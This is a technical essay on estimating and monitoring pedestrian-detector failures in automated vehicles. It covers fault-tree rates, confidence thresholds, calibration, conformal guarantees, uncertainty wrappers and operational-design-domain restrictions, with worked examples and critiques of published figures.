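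Dai ran a detector called PointPillars on KITTI, a standard driving dataset, and filled the gaps with published values and expert judgement. The thesis reports that weather contributes 45.76% to detection failures. This figure is the probability that adverse weather was present given that detection failed. The increase of about eight percentage points from the prior probability of 37.78% is more informative.

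### Does perception fail 46 times in a billion hours?

Some fault tree analyses assign perception a very low failure rate without measuring its performance. In *Advancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Dai and Kantarci (2025) assign it 46.06 FIT ("failures in time", or failures per billion hours). They describe the perception system as the largest contributor to collision risk.

Dai and Kantarci start with a target limit of 100 FIT for collisions, which they borrow from the ISO 26262 target for random hardware failures. They then "randomly assign failure rates to basic events" so that the total stays at this limit. They convert the fault tree into a Bayesian network to refine the rates, but this step adds no observations of a real perception system.

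Perception's large share mostly reflects how the tree was drawn. The tree contains 18 basic events that can each cause a collision on their own, and their rates add up to 100 FIT. Eight of the 18 events, or 44%, belong to perception, so its 46% share is close to what it would have if the total were divided equally among the events. If an analyst merged misclassified and undetected objects into one event and repeated the procedure, perception would probably appear safer.

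The target for failing to detect an object is 6.46 FIT, or one failure in about 155 million hours. The object-detection network in Dai's thesis starts with a 12.81% probability for an event with almost the same name. Both figures can be right only if they measure different things. Suppose, as an invented example, that a car meets ten pedestrians an hour and fails to detect 1% of them. That is 0.1 misses an hour, or 100 million FIT. The car would meet a target of 6.46 FIT for collisions only if no more than about one miss in 15 million led to a collision. The basic event in the tree therefore has to mean a miss that nothing else in the car corrects and that ends in a collision, whereas a detector's test score includes every miss, even those corrected in the next camera frame.

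Converting a score into an hourly rate can also go wrong. In *Components and their failure rates in autonomous driving* (2023), Richter, Puig Walz and colleagues use a test in which a pedestrian detector with a camera and lidar was 99.16% accurate over 8,000 frames, or 267 seconds. They calculate:

λ = −ln(0.9916) / 267 s ≈ 0.114 per hour

This formula treats 0.84% as the chance of at least one failure during the whole test. If 0.84% is instead the share of frames with an error, the test contained about 67 errors, or roughly 900 an hour. That rate is about 8,000 times higher than the formula's result, a factor equal to the number of frames in the test.

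Better data are hard to find. Richter and colleagues report that an earlier fault tree for automated vehicles took its radar failure probability from a 1954 publication. Its camera and lidar figures came from a source that described them as arbitrary.

### Accuracy without the right answers

The most serious objection to performance bands is that a car cannot measure its own accuracy while driving. A gauge can measure a pump's flow without a reference value, but calculating recall requires the ground truth, in this case the number of pedestrians who were actually there. The bands therefore seem to fail the test that someone must be able to recognise a state.

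People or a slower, more accurate model can supply the ground truth later by labelling recorded drives, and later frames can expose earlier errors. For example, if the detector first reports a pedestrian at 20 metres, an analyst can trace the person back through earlier frames and count the misses at 40 metres. Such data are enough to estimate the probability of each band, how long it lasts and how often the detector moves between bands. However, they come too late for a car that needs to slow down now, and a person whom the detector never reports is found only if someone labels the footage independently of the detector.

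Redundant sensors can provide an estimate of recall during the drive. If radar finds 200 pedestrians and the camera reports 180 of them, the camera's estimated recall is 0.90. This works only if the two sensors miss people independently. Suppose 1,000 pedestrians are present and 50 are invisible to both sensors. If the radar finds the other 950 and the camera reports 931 of those, the estimate is 0.98 but the true recall is 0.931. The estimate is least reliable when it matters most, in rain or darkness that affects both sensors.

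*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) proposes treating a model's wrong outputs like component failures and protecting against them with at least three redundant models. Developers would give each model different inputs, or use different designs, training data and development teams. This should make shared errors less common, but developers would still need labelled data to measure how common they are. The paper also proposes a separate safety monitor that checks the model's output or the movement of the actuators, and can stop the model or substitute a safe value. The monitor could catch an impossible steering command, but would probably not catch a missed pedestrian.

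The third option is a proxy, a quantity the car can measure that tends to change with accuracy. Khound and colleagues want a monitor to recognise the type and severity of a camera fault and estimate the risk from the model's performance under that fault, which they measured beforehand. Other candidates are image brightness, objects that vanish for a few frames and reappear, and the model's own confidence. Engineers have to check any proxy against labelled data, and its relationship to accuracy may not hold under conditions they did not test. For example, a monitor that has learned to recognise blur and speckle noise may not react to low sun.

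Performance bands are therefore most useful for analysing recorded data, where an engineer can count the misses and check the cut points. A car that must change its behaviour when its detector degrades also needs a proxy for measured performance. Engineers can then use the bands to test how often that proxy puts the detector in the wrong state.

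## States defined by the model's own confidence

Most neural networks attach a confidence score to each output, such as 0.93 for "pedestrian". Unlike recall, the score is available while the car is driving, so it can serve as the proxy that performance bands require. Engineers choose a threshold, and the car treats the network as nominal when the score is above it and as degraded when below. This works only if low scores tend to accompany wrong outputs.

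### Reading the state at the moment of use

Analysts normally fix every probability in a fault tree before a system enters service. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) proposes estimating the uncertainty of each output during operation instead. In its example, one car follows another, and the safe gap depends on how hard the leader can brake, which depends on the grip of the road. A learned model estimates the friction coefficient. The dangerous error is an estimate that is too low, because it understates how hard the leader can brake and the follower then leaves too small a gap.

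If the uncertainty of a friction estimate exceeds a limit, a component called an uncertainty supervisor replaces the estimate with the highest friction the leader could encounter. In a simulation with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, a follower that always assumes this worst case needs an average gap of 14.7 metres. The supervisor reduces the gap to 12.6 metres, and a more flexible design that picks a safe value from a full probability distribution reduces it to 10.6 metres.

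These savings depend on accurate uncertainty estimates, and Groß and colleagues assumed the error distributions rather than measuring them. They allow an uncertainty of one in 100,000 when a driver is supervising and one in a million otherwise. To confirm even the first figure with 95% confidence, developers would need about 300,000 independent labelled cases with no dangerous errors.

In *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, Aravantinos and Schlicht (2020) explain that when engineers cannot make a failure rare enough, they add a mechanism that detects it and reacts to it. A confidence threshold can detect the failure. The component fails as often as before, but fewer failures have dangerous consequences. Engineers usually reserve such mechanisms for random hardware failures, whereas a network's errors are systematic. Aravantinos and Schlicht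 argue that the mechanisms can suit networks too, because nobody can predict how a network will respond when a pedestrian moves slightly within the image, just as nobody knows the state of every atom in a piece of hardware.

They also argue that a fault is either present or absent, so a continuous score is useful only for making a yes-or-no decision.

### Four outcomes of a threshold

A threshold produces four outcomes, because each output is either right or wrong and the car either accepts or withholds it. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics* (Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues, 2020) uses this division to compare ways of estimating confidence. In a made-up example, a network makes 10,000 decisions, of which 200 are wrong. With the threshold in place, the car withholds 1,000 of the decisions, including 150 of the wrong ones.

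| Outcome | Decisions | State | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and accepted | 8,950 | Nominal | The car acts on a correct output |
| Right and withheld | 850 | Degraded | The car uses its fallback unnecessarily |
| Wrong and withheld | 150 | Degraded | The fallback replaces a wrong output |
| Wrong and accepted | 50 | Failed, but undetected | The car acts on a wrong output |

The error rate among accepted outputs falls from 2% to 50/9,000, or 0.56%, at 90% coverage. Henne and colleagues divide by all inputs instead and would report a "remaining error rate" of 0.5%. The threshold rejects 150 of the 200 errors, so its diagnostic coverage, the ISO 26262 term for the share of faults that a mechanism detects, is 75%.

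The improvement requires 1,000 handovers to the fallback, which might be the driver. If the driver responds badly to 2% of them, that adds 20 dangerous events to the 50 undetected errors, for a total of 70 instead of the original 200. If the driver responds badly to 15%, the total is 200 again. In general, withholding reduces dangerous events only if the fallback fails less often than the network would have on the same inputs. This condition may be hard to meet, since fog that obscures a camera's view also makes it harder for a driver to see. Drivers may also stop responding promptly if 850 of every 1,000 handovers are unnecessary.

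The fault tree therefore needs two branches under an OR gate. One is a wrong output that is accepted, with a probability of 0.005 per decision. The other is an AND gate that joins a withheld output, with a probability of 0.1, to a failure of the fallback given that the output was withheld. The risk of the degraded state depends on the fallback. A longer following distance is usually safer than a sudden handover, even if the same confidence score triggers either one.

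Henne and colleagues tested five methods on three sets of images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, a high enough confidence threshold reduced the remaining errors from almost 12% of all outputs to 2%. Only 75% of outputs were then both correct and accepted, so the system would use its fallback for the remaining 23%.

The four outcomes suit a classifier, which gives an answer for every input, better than a detector. A pedestrian the detector never reports has no score to compare with the threshold. Many detectors also discard low-scoring detections, so raising the threshold makes the car more likely to treat the road as empty than to receive a warning. Engineers can keep weak detections and mark them as uncertain, for example so that the car slows for any possible pedestrian with a score between 0.3 and 0.6, but this does not help when a person produces no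 detection at all.

### Calibration and its measurement

*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detection in unfamiliar settings, defines a detector as calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of its outputs with a score of 0.8 should be correct. The survey treats calibration as a property of the model's outputs that can deteriorate separately from other aspects of its performance. Calibrated scores let a risk analyst estimate the error rate without labels. If 9,000 accepted outputs have calibrated scores averaging 0.9944, the analyst can expect about 50 errors.

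The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Developers sort labelled outputs into bins by score and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share that are correct:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of outputs in bin b and n is the total. Suppose 600 of 1,000 outputs have an average confidence of 0.95 and 90% of them are right, while the other 400 have an average confidence of 0.70 and 60% are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

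Networks are often overconfident. Aravantinos and Schlicht attribute this to training on labels that assign all the probability to the correct class, which rewards extreme scores. One remedy is temperature scaling, in which developers use labelled data to choose a constant, then divide the network's raw scores by it before converting them to probabilities.

A low ECE does not make a threshold useful. In the example with 200 errors in 10,000 decisions, a network that gives every output a score of 0.98 is perfectly calibrated on average, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Halving a calibrated network's scores ruins its calibration but leaves the outputs in the same order, so a threshold at half the old value would withhold the same outputs.

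### What the guarantees cover

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, show how to choose a threshold that guarantees a maximum error rate among accepted outputs. Developers start with a trained network, a set of labelled examples that it has not seen, a target error rate and a small probability δ that the guarantee fails. They sort the examples by confidence and search for the threshold that accepts as many as possible while keeping an upper bound on the error rate below the target. If k of the n accepted examples are wrong, the bound b is the solution of:

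Σ_{j=0}^{k} C(n, j) · b^j · (1 − b)^(n−j) = δ

The bound b is the error rate at which the probability of seeing k or fewer errors would be δ. For the 50 errors among 9,000 accepted decisions, with δ = 0.001 and a threshold fixed in advance, b is about 0.84%, compared with the measured 0.56%. Because the search tries several thresholds, Geifman and El-Yaniv divide δ by the number of steps, which raises b further.

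The method was tested on a CIFAR-10 network with an error rate of about 6.5%. With a target error rate of 1%, the network accepted 78.6% of new test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a 5% target, it accepted 96.0% and got 4.9% of those wrong. The error rate on accepted images stayed below the published bound for all six targets.

The error bounds that Geifman and El-Yaniv published look too tight for the claimed 99.9% certainty. For the 1% target, the network made about 31 errors on roughly 3,900 accepted examples in the set used to choose the threshold. Their formula gives a bound of about 1.5% for those counts, but they report 0.99%. The method is still sound, but developers should recalculate the bound rather than expect such high coverage from so few examples.

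The guarantee also applies only to the average error rate over all accepted inputs. Like the average miss rate in the pedestrian example, it can hide a much higher error rate on wet nights.

Conformal prediction gives another kind of guarantee, for a set of possible answers instead of a single one. Suppose a classifier has to identify the object ahead. Developers take 999 labelled examples and calculate 1 minus the classifier's confidence in the correct class for each. They sort these values and use the 950th smallest as a cut-off. For a new image, the classifier returns every class for which 1 minus the confidence is no higher than the cut-off. This set has at least a 95% probability of including the correct class, because the value for the new image's correct class is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 values.

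The guarantee that 95% of the sets contain the true class holds however poor the model is, but a poor model returns larger sets. An engineer could treat "pedestrian" alone as a nominal output and "pedestrian or cyclist" as a degraded one. The guarantee covers all the sets together, so fewer than 95% of the nominal outputs may be right. If 90% of sets contain a single class and the 5% that are wrong are all among them, the error rate for single-class outputs is 5.6%. A variant of the method sets a detector's threshold to keep its average miss rate below a limit, which is closer to what a pedestrian detector needs.

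Both methods assume that future inputs resemble the labelled examples. Geifman and El-Yaniv require independent examples from the same distribution as the new inputs. Conformal prediction needs only exchangeability, meaning that reordering the old and new examples would not change their joint probability. Neither condition holds if the developers collected their examples in summer and the car is driving through snow. Consecutive video frames are also a problem because 5,000 frames from one drive contain much less information than 5,000 independent images.

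### Inferring faults from disagreement

The network that makes an error also produces the confidence score, so the same weakness can affect both. Runtime monitors avoid this by checking for contradictions between modules. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2023) tested such monitors in simulation on Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software.

Their monitor compares lists of obstacles from the camera, the radar, the lidar and the module that combines them. It checks six pairs of lists for three kinds of discrepancy: different numbers of obstacles, positions at least 2.5 metres apart, and different object classes. A probabilistic model called a factor graph uses the 18 results to infer which modules and outputs are faulty.

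The factor graph was right in 93.3% of its judgements, including 96.7% of those about outputs and 83.0% of those about modules. Most possible faults are absent at any given moment, so a monitor can be highly accurate while missing many of the faults that do occur. Antonante and colleagues also report a recall of 67%, which means the factor graph missed about a third of the faults. These results may be optimistic, because a random split of the data could divide moments only 0.3 seconds apart between the training and test sets.

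A simpler rule, which raised an alarm whenever a check failed, was better at detecting whether anything was wrong. It was right 89% of the time, compared with 77% for the factor graph, which sometimes classified a failed check as a false alarm. A car might therefore use the simple rule to decide whether to slow down, while engineers use the factor graph to find the faulty module.

These monitors can fail when sensors miss the same object. In another scenario, a deer crosses the road, and the radar detects it but the camera does not. The disagreement sets off an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision, and the car needs only about 1.4 seconds to stop. The deer then leaves the radar's field of view, and for a few metres both the camera and the lidar miss it. Their outputs match, so the alarm stops while the danger is increasing. Antonante and colleagues suggest a check that treats an object's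 sudden disappearance as unlikely. Keeping the car in its degraded state for several seconds after each alarm would also help. In ten repetitions under different light and weather, the monitor gave an average warning of 7.5 seconds and no false alarms, but all ten used the same deer scenario.

Another approach is to learn from past failures. Kuhn (2022), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, trained classifiers on recordings of times when a human had to take over from an automated car. The classifiers combined camera images, planned paths and the car's movements, and predicted over 86% of these failures seven seconds in advance, with a false positive rate below 15%.

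Such a monitor is less useful when failures are rare. If only 1% of driving sequences lead to a takeover, a monitor that flags 86% of those sequences and 15% of the others would give about 17 false alarms for every correct one. As with a confidence threshold, the risk in the degraded state then depends mostly on how well the driver or the car handles unnecessary alarms.

### Confidence in bad weather

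Earlier studies often tested model confidence only in familiar conditions. Geifman and El-Yaniv took the images for setting thresholds and the images for testing from the same collection. Henne and colleagues also used ordinary test images and left unfamiliar inputs to future work. Research from 2026 examines confidence when conditions change.

*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) compares the ECE of several detectors in clear and adverse weather. Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions of an image and then classifies them, had an ECE of 0.20 in clear weather and 0.28 in rain. Another detector had an ECE of 0.44 in clear weather and 0.58 at night. Detectors based on YOLO, a faster design that does both steps at once, had a low ECE in all conditions.

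Calibration does not always worsen in bad weather. The choice of detector mattered more than rain did, since the first two detectors differed by 0.24 in expected calibration error (ECE) in clear weather. However, developers usually calculate ECE only from the objects that a detector reports, which leaves out missed pedestrians. A YOLO detector could have well-calibrated scores in fog and still miss many of the people there.

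Missed objects are a particular problem when developers keep a threshold they chose in familiar conditions. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a version of Faster R-CNN that was trained on one driving dataset and tested on another. At the chosen threshold, most of its errors were missed objects. In a second experiment, researchers adjusted a detector's scores for foggy street scenes. Calibration improved, but the fog still made the detector less accurate at locating objects. Recalibration can help a car identify unreliable detections, but it does not correct their locations. Neither experiment provided a guaranteed miss rate for the new conditions.

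According to *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, a detector in an unfamiliar setting may be overconfident or underconfident, and the size of the error may vary with the type and size of object. A single correction for all scores, such as temperature scaling, could therefore make confidence more accurate for cars but less accurate for pedestrians. Temperature scaling also needs labelled data from the new setting, which developers may not have.

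New methods can reduce calibration error on corrupted data. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) proposes adjusting the confidence of 3D object detectors according to how far the detector's internal representation of an object is from its representations of familiar data. It reports better calibration than competing methods on camera and lidar data with ten kinds of artificial corruption. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports that its training method gives image classifiers a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than most alternatives at every level of corruption. Both papers report improvements relative to other methods, which does not establish that the remaining error is small enough for a safety case.

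### Is it enough to rank the errors?

Geifman and El-Yaniv reply to these concerns that a threshold works as long as wrong outputs tend to score lower than right ones, even if the scores are not accurate probabilities. An overconfident network could therefore still withhold the outputs most likely to be wrong.

Henne and colleagues provide some support for this. One of their methods, learned confidence, adds a second output that estimates whether the network's answer is correct. It was poorly calibrated because it gave low scores to many correct answers, but it still had the second-best balance of remaining error and accuracy on CIFAR-10. The comparison is imperfect because they used a larger network for this method than for most of the others. With ordinary confidence scores, the larger network was both worse calibrated than the small network and worse at separating errors from correct answers,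 which is evidence against relying on the reply too heavily.

Mena, Pujol and Vitrià (2020), in *Dirichlet Uncertainty Wrappers for Actionable Algorithm Accuracy Accountability and Auditability*, tested ranking by uncertainty when classifiers that label reviews as positive or negative were applied to a new subject. A classifier trained on Yelp reviews of businesses was 89.2% accurate on similar reviews but only 77.1% accurate on film reviews. Withholding the most uncertain 10% of film reviews raised accuracy on the rest to 82.4%, and withholding 30% raised it to 93.6%. Across four such changes, withholding 10% improved accuracy by 3.4 to 5.9 percentage points.

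Ranking can therefore remain useful when accuracy falls. But Mena and colleagues obtained these rankings from an additional model they trained on labelled reviews of the new kind. The original classifier's uncertainty ranked errors less well in all four cases. A car that encounters fog for the first time has no labelled examples of fog to learn a better ranking from.

Even a good ranking does not provide the error probability required for a fault tree. Suppose the network from the earlier example makes 10,000 decisions in fog and gets 1,000 wrong instead of 200. The threshold still withholds 1,000 outputs and still catches three quarters of the errors. This leaves 250 errors among 9,000 accepted outputs, or 2.8%, five times the rate in the original conditions.

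Aravantinos and Schlicht recommend measuring how many faults a threshold detects instead of establishing what each score means. This avoids much of the difficulty with calibration, but in the fog example diagnostic coverage stays at 75% while the risk rises fivefold. Engineers therefore also need the number of errors that go undetected in each condition, and the car must be able to detect which condition it is in. Some uncertainty wrappers, which are models attached to the original one, estimate the chance of error from operating conditions such as rain and darkness.

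## States defined by operating conditions

A car that relies on a confidence threshold still has to detect fog, so engineers can instead define the pedestrian detector's states by weather and light. The detector is then nominal in dry daylight and degraded in heavy rain or fog, whatever score it gives to a particular image.

Heavy rain is a good condition for defining a degraded state. A rain sensor can confirm it without anyone knowing which pedestrians the detector has missed. Weather services have recorded rainfall for decades, so engineers can look up how common heavy rain is. It also tends to last minutes or hours, which gives a car time to slow down, whereas a confidence score can change from one frame to the next.

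Engineers use operating conditions to specify where an automated vehicle may drive. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) defines the operational domain as the attributes of a vehicle's surroundings, including terrain, roads, weather and traffic. The operational design domain is the part of the operational domain in which the vehicle is designed to operate safely. Dividing the design domain into cells, each with its own failure probability, produces a set of states.

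### The sum over conditions

The total failure probability is:

P(failure) = Σ_c P(c) · P(failure | c)

Here c ranges over the conditions, P(c) is the share of demands in condition c, and P(failure | c) is the failure probability in that condition. The average miss rate of 0.0073 in the pedestrian example is such a sum. The formula is Pai's definition of failure probability with the inputs grouped by condition, since P(failure | c) = Σₓ P(x | c) · e(x) for the inputs x within c. It is exact as long as every demand falls under exactly one condition.

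The grouping is useful because developers can estimate P(c) from weather records and traffic counts, and P(failure | c) separately from tests of the detector. They can therefore test the detector on as many pedestrians on wet nights as in dry daylight, which gives a good estimate for both conditions, and then weight the results by P(c) to reflect how often each condition occurs. The carmaker has to update P(c) if it starts selling in a rainier country, and P(failure | c) if it retrains the network. In a fault tree, an AND gate joins each condition to a miss within it, and an OR gate joins the outputs of the AND gates.

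The frequencies assigned to operating conditions need care. For their simulation of following distances, Groß and colleagues assumed 300 days a year of dry weather, 100 of light rain, 60 of snow and 5 of heavy or freezing rain, which adds up to 465 days. If the figures are relative weights, dry weather accounts for 65% of the total. If the categories overlap, days with dry weather make up 82% of the year. Days are also the wrong unit for a pedestrian detector if fewer people walk in the rain.

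### How an uncertainty wrapper works

An engineer could choose the operating conditions by hand or find them from data with the uncertainty wrapper, which Michael Kläs and colleagues developed at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering. The wrapper treats the original model as a black box and gives an upper bound on the probability that each output is wrong.

The design follows the classification of uncertainty in Kläs's *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (2018). Model-fit uncertainty comes from the limits of the model itself. Input-quality uncertainty is the additional risk from poor input conditions, such as rain or a dirty lens. Scope-compliance uncertainty is the risk that someone is using the model outside the conditions for which its developers trained and validated it, as when a classifier of German traffic signs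 is used in France.

Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, describe how to build a wrapper. For a pedestrian detector, the steps are:

1. Developers define the target application scope, such as driving in German cities with pedestrians up to 25 metres away.
2. They list quality factors that might affect the detector within that scope, and choose a way to measure each. For rain, this could be a rain sensor or a neural network trained to recognise rain.
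3. They run the detector on labelled images and record the quality factors for each one, along with whether the detector was right.
4. An algorithm builds a decision tree from these records. It finds the question that best separates right outputs from wrong ones, such as whether the pedestrian is more than 15 metres away, and then splits each group again. The final groups, called leaves, are the conditions c in the sum.
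5. Developers run the detector on new labelled images that contain the conditions in realistic proportions. They count the errors in each leaf and calculate an upper bound on its error rate at a chosen confidence level.
6. A separate scope model estimates the chance that the car is outside the target scope. It might check GPS coordinates against fixed limits, or measure how similar the current data are to the development data.
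7. During use, the wrapper finds the leaf for the current input and combines its bound with the scope estimate.

The fifth step needs new images because the algorithm chose the leaves to fit the old ones, and some leaves will look safer on those images than they are. The bound also depends on how many examples a leaf contains. For a leaf with no errors in n independent examples, the exact bound at 99.9% confidence is 1 − 0.001^(1/n), which is 3.4% for 200 examples and 0.7% for 1,000. A rare condition therefore gets a high bound even if the detector made no mistakes in it.

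A cautious way to combine the two estimates is to assume the detector is always wrong outside its scope. If the leaf's bound is 5% and the chance of being out of scope is 1%, the total is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05, or about 6%.

Unlike a confidence score, the tree is readable. An expert who sees the bound fall as rain gets heavier can ask whether the data are at fault. However, the tree splits at fixed thresholds, so pedestrians at 14.9 and 15.1 metres may get very different bounds.

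### Pedestrians, traffic signs and blood cells

Studies of the wrapper measure its performance with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability of an error and the outcome (1 for an error, 0 for a correct output). It has three parts:

Brier score = variance − resolution + unreliability

Variance depends only on the overall error rate. Resolution measures how much the error rate differs between leaves, and unreliability measures how far the stated rates are from the observed ones. Resolution divided by variance is the share of the variation in errors that the leaves explain.

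Gerber and colleagues tested their wrapper on the YOLOv3 detector in a driving simulator. They built the tree from 1.2 million examples in evenly varied weather. They used about 400,000 examples each for calibration and evaluation, with weather drawn from ten years of German records. The tree's predicted error rates were close to the observed rates, with an unreliability of 0.0007.

The quality factors included precipitation, fog, the position of the sun, the pedestrian's distance and how much of the person was hidden. The simulator recorded all these values, so the study does not show how well a car could measure them. A car also cannot measure its distance to a pedestrian it has not detected, so when it misses someone completely, it cannot use some branches of the tree unless another sensor finds the person.

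In the second study, *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) started with 1,307 series of real photographs, each showing a German traffic sign as a car approaches. They added nine kinds of artificial degradation, such as rain, darkness, motion blur and a steamed-up lens, in combinations based on German weather records and street locations. The classifier got 7.9% of the images wrong.

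They then took a vote over the classifier's answers for successive images of the same sign, which lowered the average error rate to 5.6%, and to 3.7% by the tenth image. They also gave the tree four new factors: the share of past answers that agreed with the current vote, the number of images so far, the number of different answers, and the total certainty behind the current vote. With these factors, the wrapper could place 66% of cases in a leaf with an error bound of 0.72%. The original wrapper's best leaf covered about half as many cases, with a bound more than twice as high.

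Most of this improvement came from the new factors, which mainly measure how consistent the classifier's answers are. That makes them closer to a confidence score than to a measure of operating conditions such as the weather. After voting, the original quality factors alone explained only 7% of the variation in errors, compared with 34% when the tree also used the new factors.

The study also tested multiplying the error probabilities of successive images, so that two images with a 10% chance of error each would have a 1% chance of both being wrong. The resulting estimates were far too optimistic because the rain that caused an error in one image was usually still there in the next. Rain is a useful state because it persists, but its persistence also causes errors to occur in runs.

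*Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to flow cytometry, which identifies blood cells by the light they give off under a laser. The study used samples from 100 healthy donors, with about 65,000 measurements each, and split them into 33 for training, 33 for calibration and 34 for testing. Small neural networks identified four types of white blood cell.

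Blood samples have no obvious equivalent of rain, so the quality factors came from the measurements themselves, including the light intensities, the density of similar measurements in the same sample, and the share of neighbouring cells with the same predicted type. For natural killer cells, the hardest type to identify, the best combination of factors lowered the Brier score from 0.0051 to 0.0043. The extra factors did not help for two types that the networks already identified very accurately.

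Jöckel and colleagues added up the bounds for individual cells to get a range for the number of cells of each type in a sample. The range usually contained the true number and was wider for samples that the network had misjudged, but in some samples it was too narrow. They suspect this is because the calculation assumes that cells are independent, and cells from the same donor are not. The 2.3 million calibration measurements came from only 33 people, and collecting enough independent samples would be impractical. The traffic-sign study has a similar weakness, since its roughly 110,000 calibration images came from 392 original series. Even so, its bounds were almost never too low on the test images.

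| Task | Confidence level of the bounds | Share of variation in errors explained |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated pedestrians (Gerber and colleagues) | 99.99% | 40% |
| Single images of traffic signs (Groß and colleagues) | 99.9% | 10% |
| Successive images, with the four new factors (Groß and colleagues) | 99.9% | 34% |
| Natural killer cells, best combination (Jöckel and colleagues) | 99% | 43% |

Operating conditions can strongly affect the error rate even when they explain only 10% of the variation in errors. In the fictitious pedestrian example, the detector is a hundred times more likely to miss someone on a wet night than in daylight, yet the three conditions explain only about 6% of the variation. The detector still finds nine out of ten people on a wet night, and nobody can tell from the weather which one it will miss. A low share does not invalidate the sum over conditions, since the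 total is correct for any exclusive and exhaustive division. But it does mean that the car will slow down for many images that the detector would have got right.

### From a condition to an operating mode

The simplest rule for responding to operating conditions is for the car to end automated driving at the edge of its operational design domain. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) note in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* that ISO 34503, the standard for describing such domains, then calls for a handover or a minimal risk manoeuvre, a stop made as safely as possible.

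A less drastic option is to shrink the domain while the car is driving. In *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, Colwell proposes that the car store a description of its domain and update it as its capabilities change. Brettin and colleagues explain that a car whose detection range falls after a sensor failure can continue in a degraded operation mode within a restricted operational domain. They compare this with a proposal by Koopman and colleagues to divide the domain in advance into many "micro-ODDs", each with its own driving behaviour, such as slower driving on ice.

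Colwell starts from a fault and Koopman from the conditions, but the two approaches fit together for a learned detector. Heavy rain shortens its range just as a failed sensor might, even though nothing is broken. Engineers can then calculate a speed limit from the distance needed to stop:

v · t + v² / (2a) ≤ r

Suppose a vehicle has a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. If its detector reliably finds pedestrians at 60 metres, the vehicle can travel at about 80 km/h and still stop within that distance. If heavy rain halves the range to 30 metres, the limit falls to 54 km/h. The degraded mode is then a speed limit calculated from a measured range, although engineers still have to choose how reliable detection must be.

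In *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, Ferreira and Fallahi (2026) multiply a sensor's normal contribution to a capability by one factor for operating conditions, such as weather, and another for any fault. A camera with a normal contribution of 0.9 scores 0.45 if either rain alone or a fault alone halves its performance. The capabilities that the car must retain depend on whether it has to keep driving in a degraded mode or only perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. A weakened camera might be good enough for pulling over but not for finishing the trip. All the values in the case study are synthetic, so it demonstrates the method but doesn't show where real thresholds should be.

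The benefit of knowing the conditions can be modest. In the following-distance simulation by Groß and colleagues, the average gap was 13.7 metres when a single estimate of the friction model's error was used for all weather, only about a metre more than when the uncertainty supervisor evaluated each estimate separately. Their best design, which also allowed more uncertainty when a driver was supervising, reduced the worst-case gap by 29%, but the reduction falls to 13% if the car reacts as slowly as a human driver.

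A fallback also has to work in the conditions that trigger it. Brettin and colleagues give the example of an automated car that reaches a construction site it was not designed for and asks a remote operator to drive it through. If the connection fails halfway, the operator cannot control the car, and the automation may be unable to stop it safely. Brettin and colleagues propose limiting the permitted domain to conditions in which a dedicated system can still perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. Similarly, in fog, a car cannot rely on its impaired detector to find a safe place to stop.

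### Learning which conditions to exclude

A carmaker might want to know which conditions to exclude from the domain before the car is on the road. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, describe a monitor that learns such conditions as readable rules. It groups images into "dataclouds", each with a typical example called a prototype. Membership is fuzzy, meaning that an image can belong to a datacloud to any degree between 0 and 1:

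μ = 1 / (1 + d² / σ²)

Here d is the distance between the image's conditions and those of the prototype, and σ is the spread of the datacloud. An image at distance σ has a membership of 0.5. Each datacloud has a rule that predicts whether the detector will make an error in similar conditions.

Salvi and colleagues trained the monitor on 6,127 images from BDD100k, a collection of real driving scenes, and tested it on another 2,626. The detector was YOLOv5. They described the operating conditions with labels for weather, road type and time of day, and with measures of brightness, contrast, clearness and blur.

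The monitor found ten dataclouds and classed two as unreliable. One contained dark, low-contrast images of city streets on clear nights. The other contained images of city streets on overcast days with a particular combination of brightness and contrast. Salvi and colleagues wrote both as exclusions in ISO 34503 format. Snowy streets in daytime remained in the permitted domain, although an engineer relying on intuition might have excluded them first.

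Salvi and colleagues then multiplied the frequency of each of the eight dataclouds left after removing the two worst conditions by its rate of missed cars, and added the results. The total was still high, at 0.23 per frame. Multiplying this by the chance that a stopped car is ahead gives about 0.0005 misses per frame, or 18 an hour at ten frames per second. They count every such miss as a crash, which is far too pessimistic because the car tracks objects over several frames.

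The monitor did little to reduce the remaining errors during use. On test images within the permitted domain, it caught missed objects in 1.75% of frames and overlooked them in 39.7%, so it caught about 4% of the errors. It caught none of the hazardous misses, which affected about 0.5% of frames. Its main advantage was that it raised few false alarms, in about 3% of frames in the test on hazardous misses, compared with 43% for a monitor that guessed at random.

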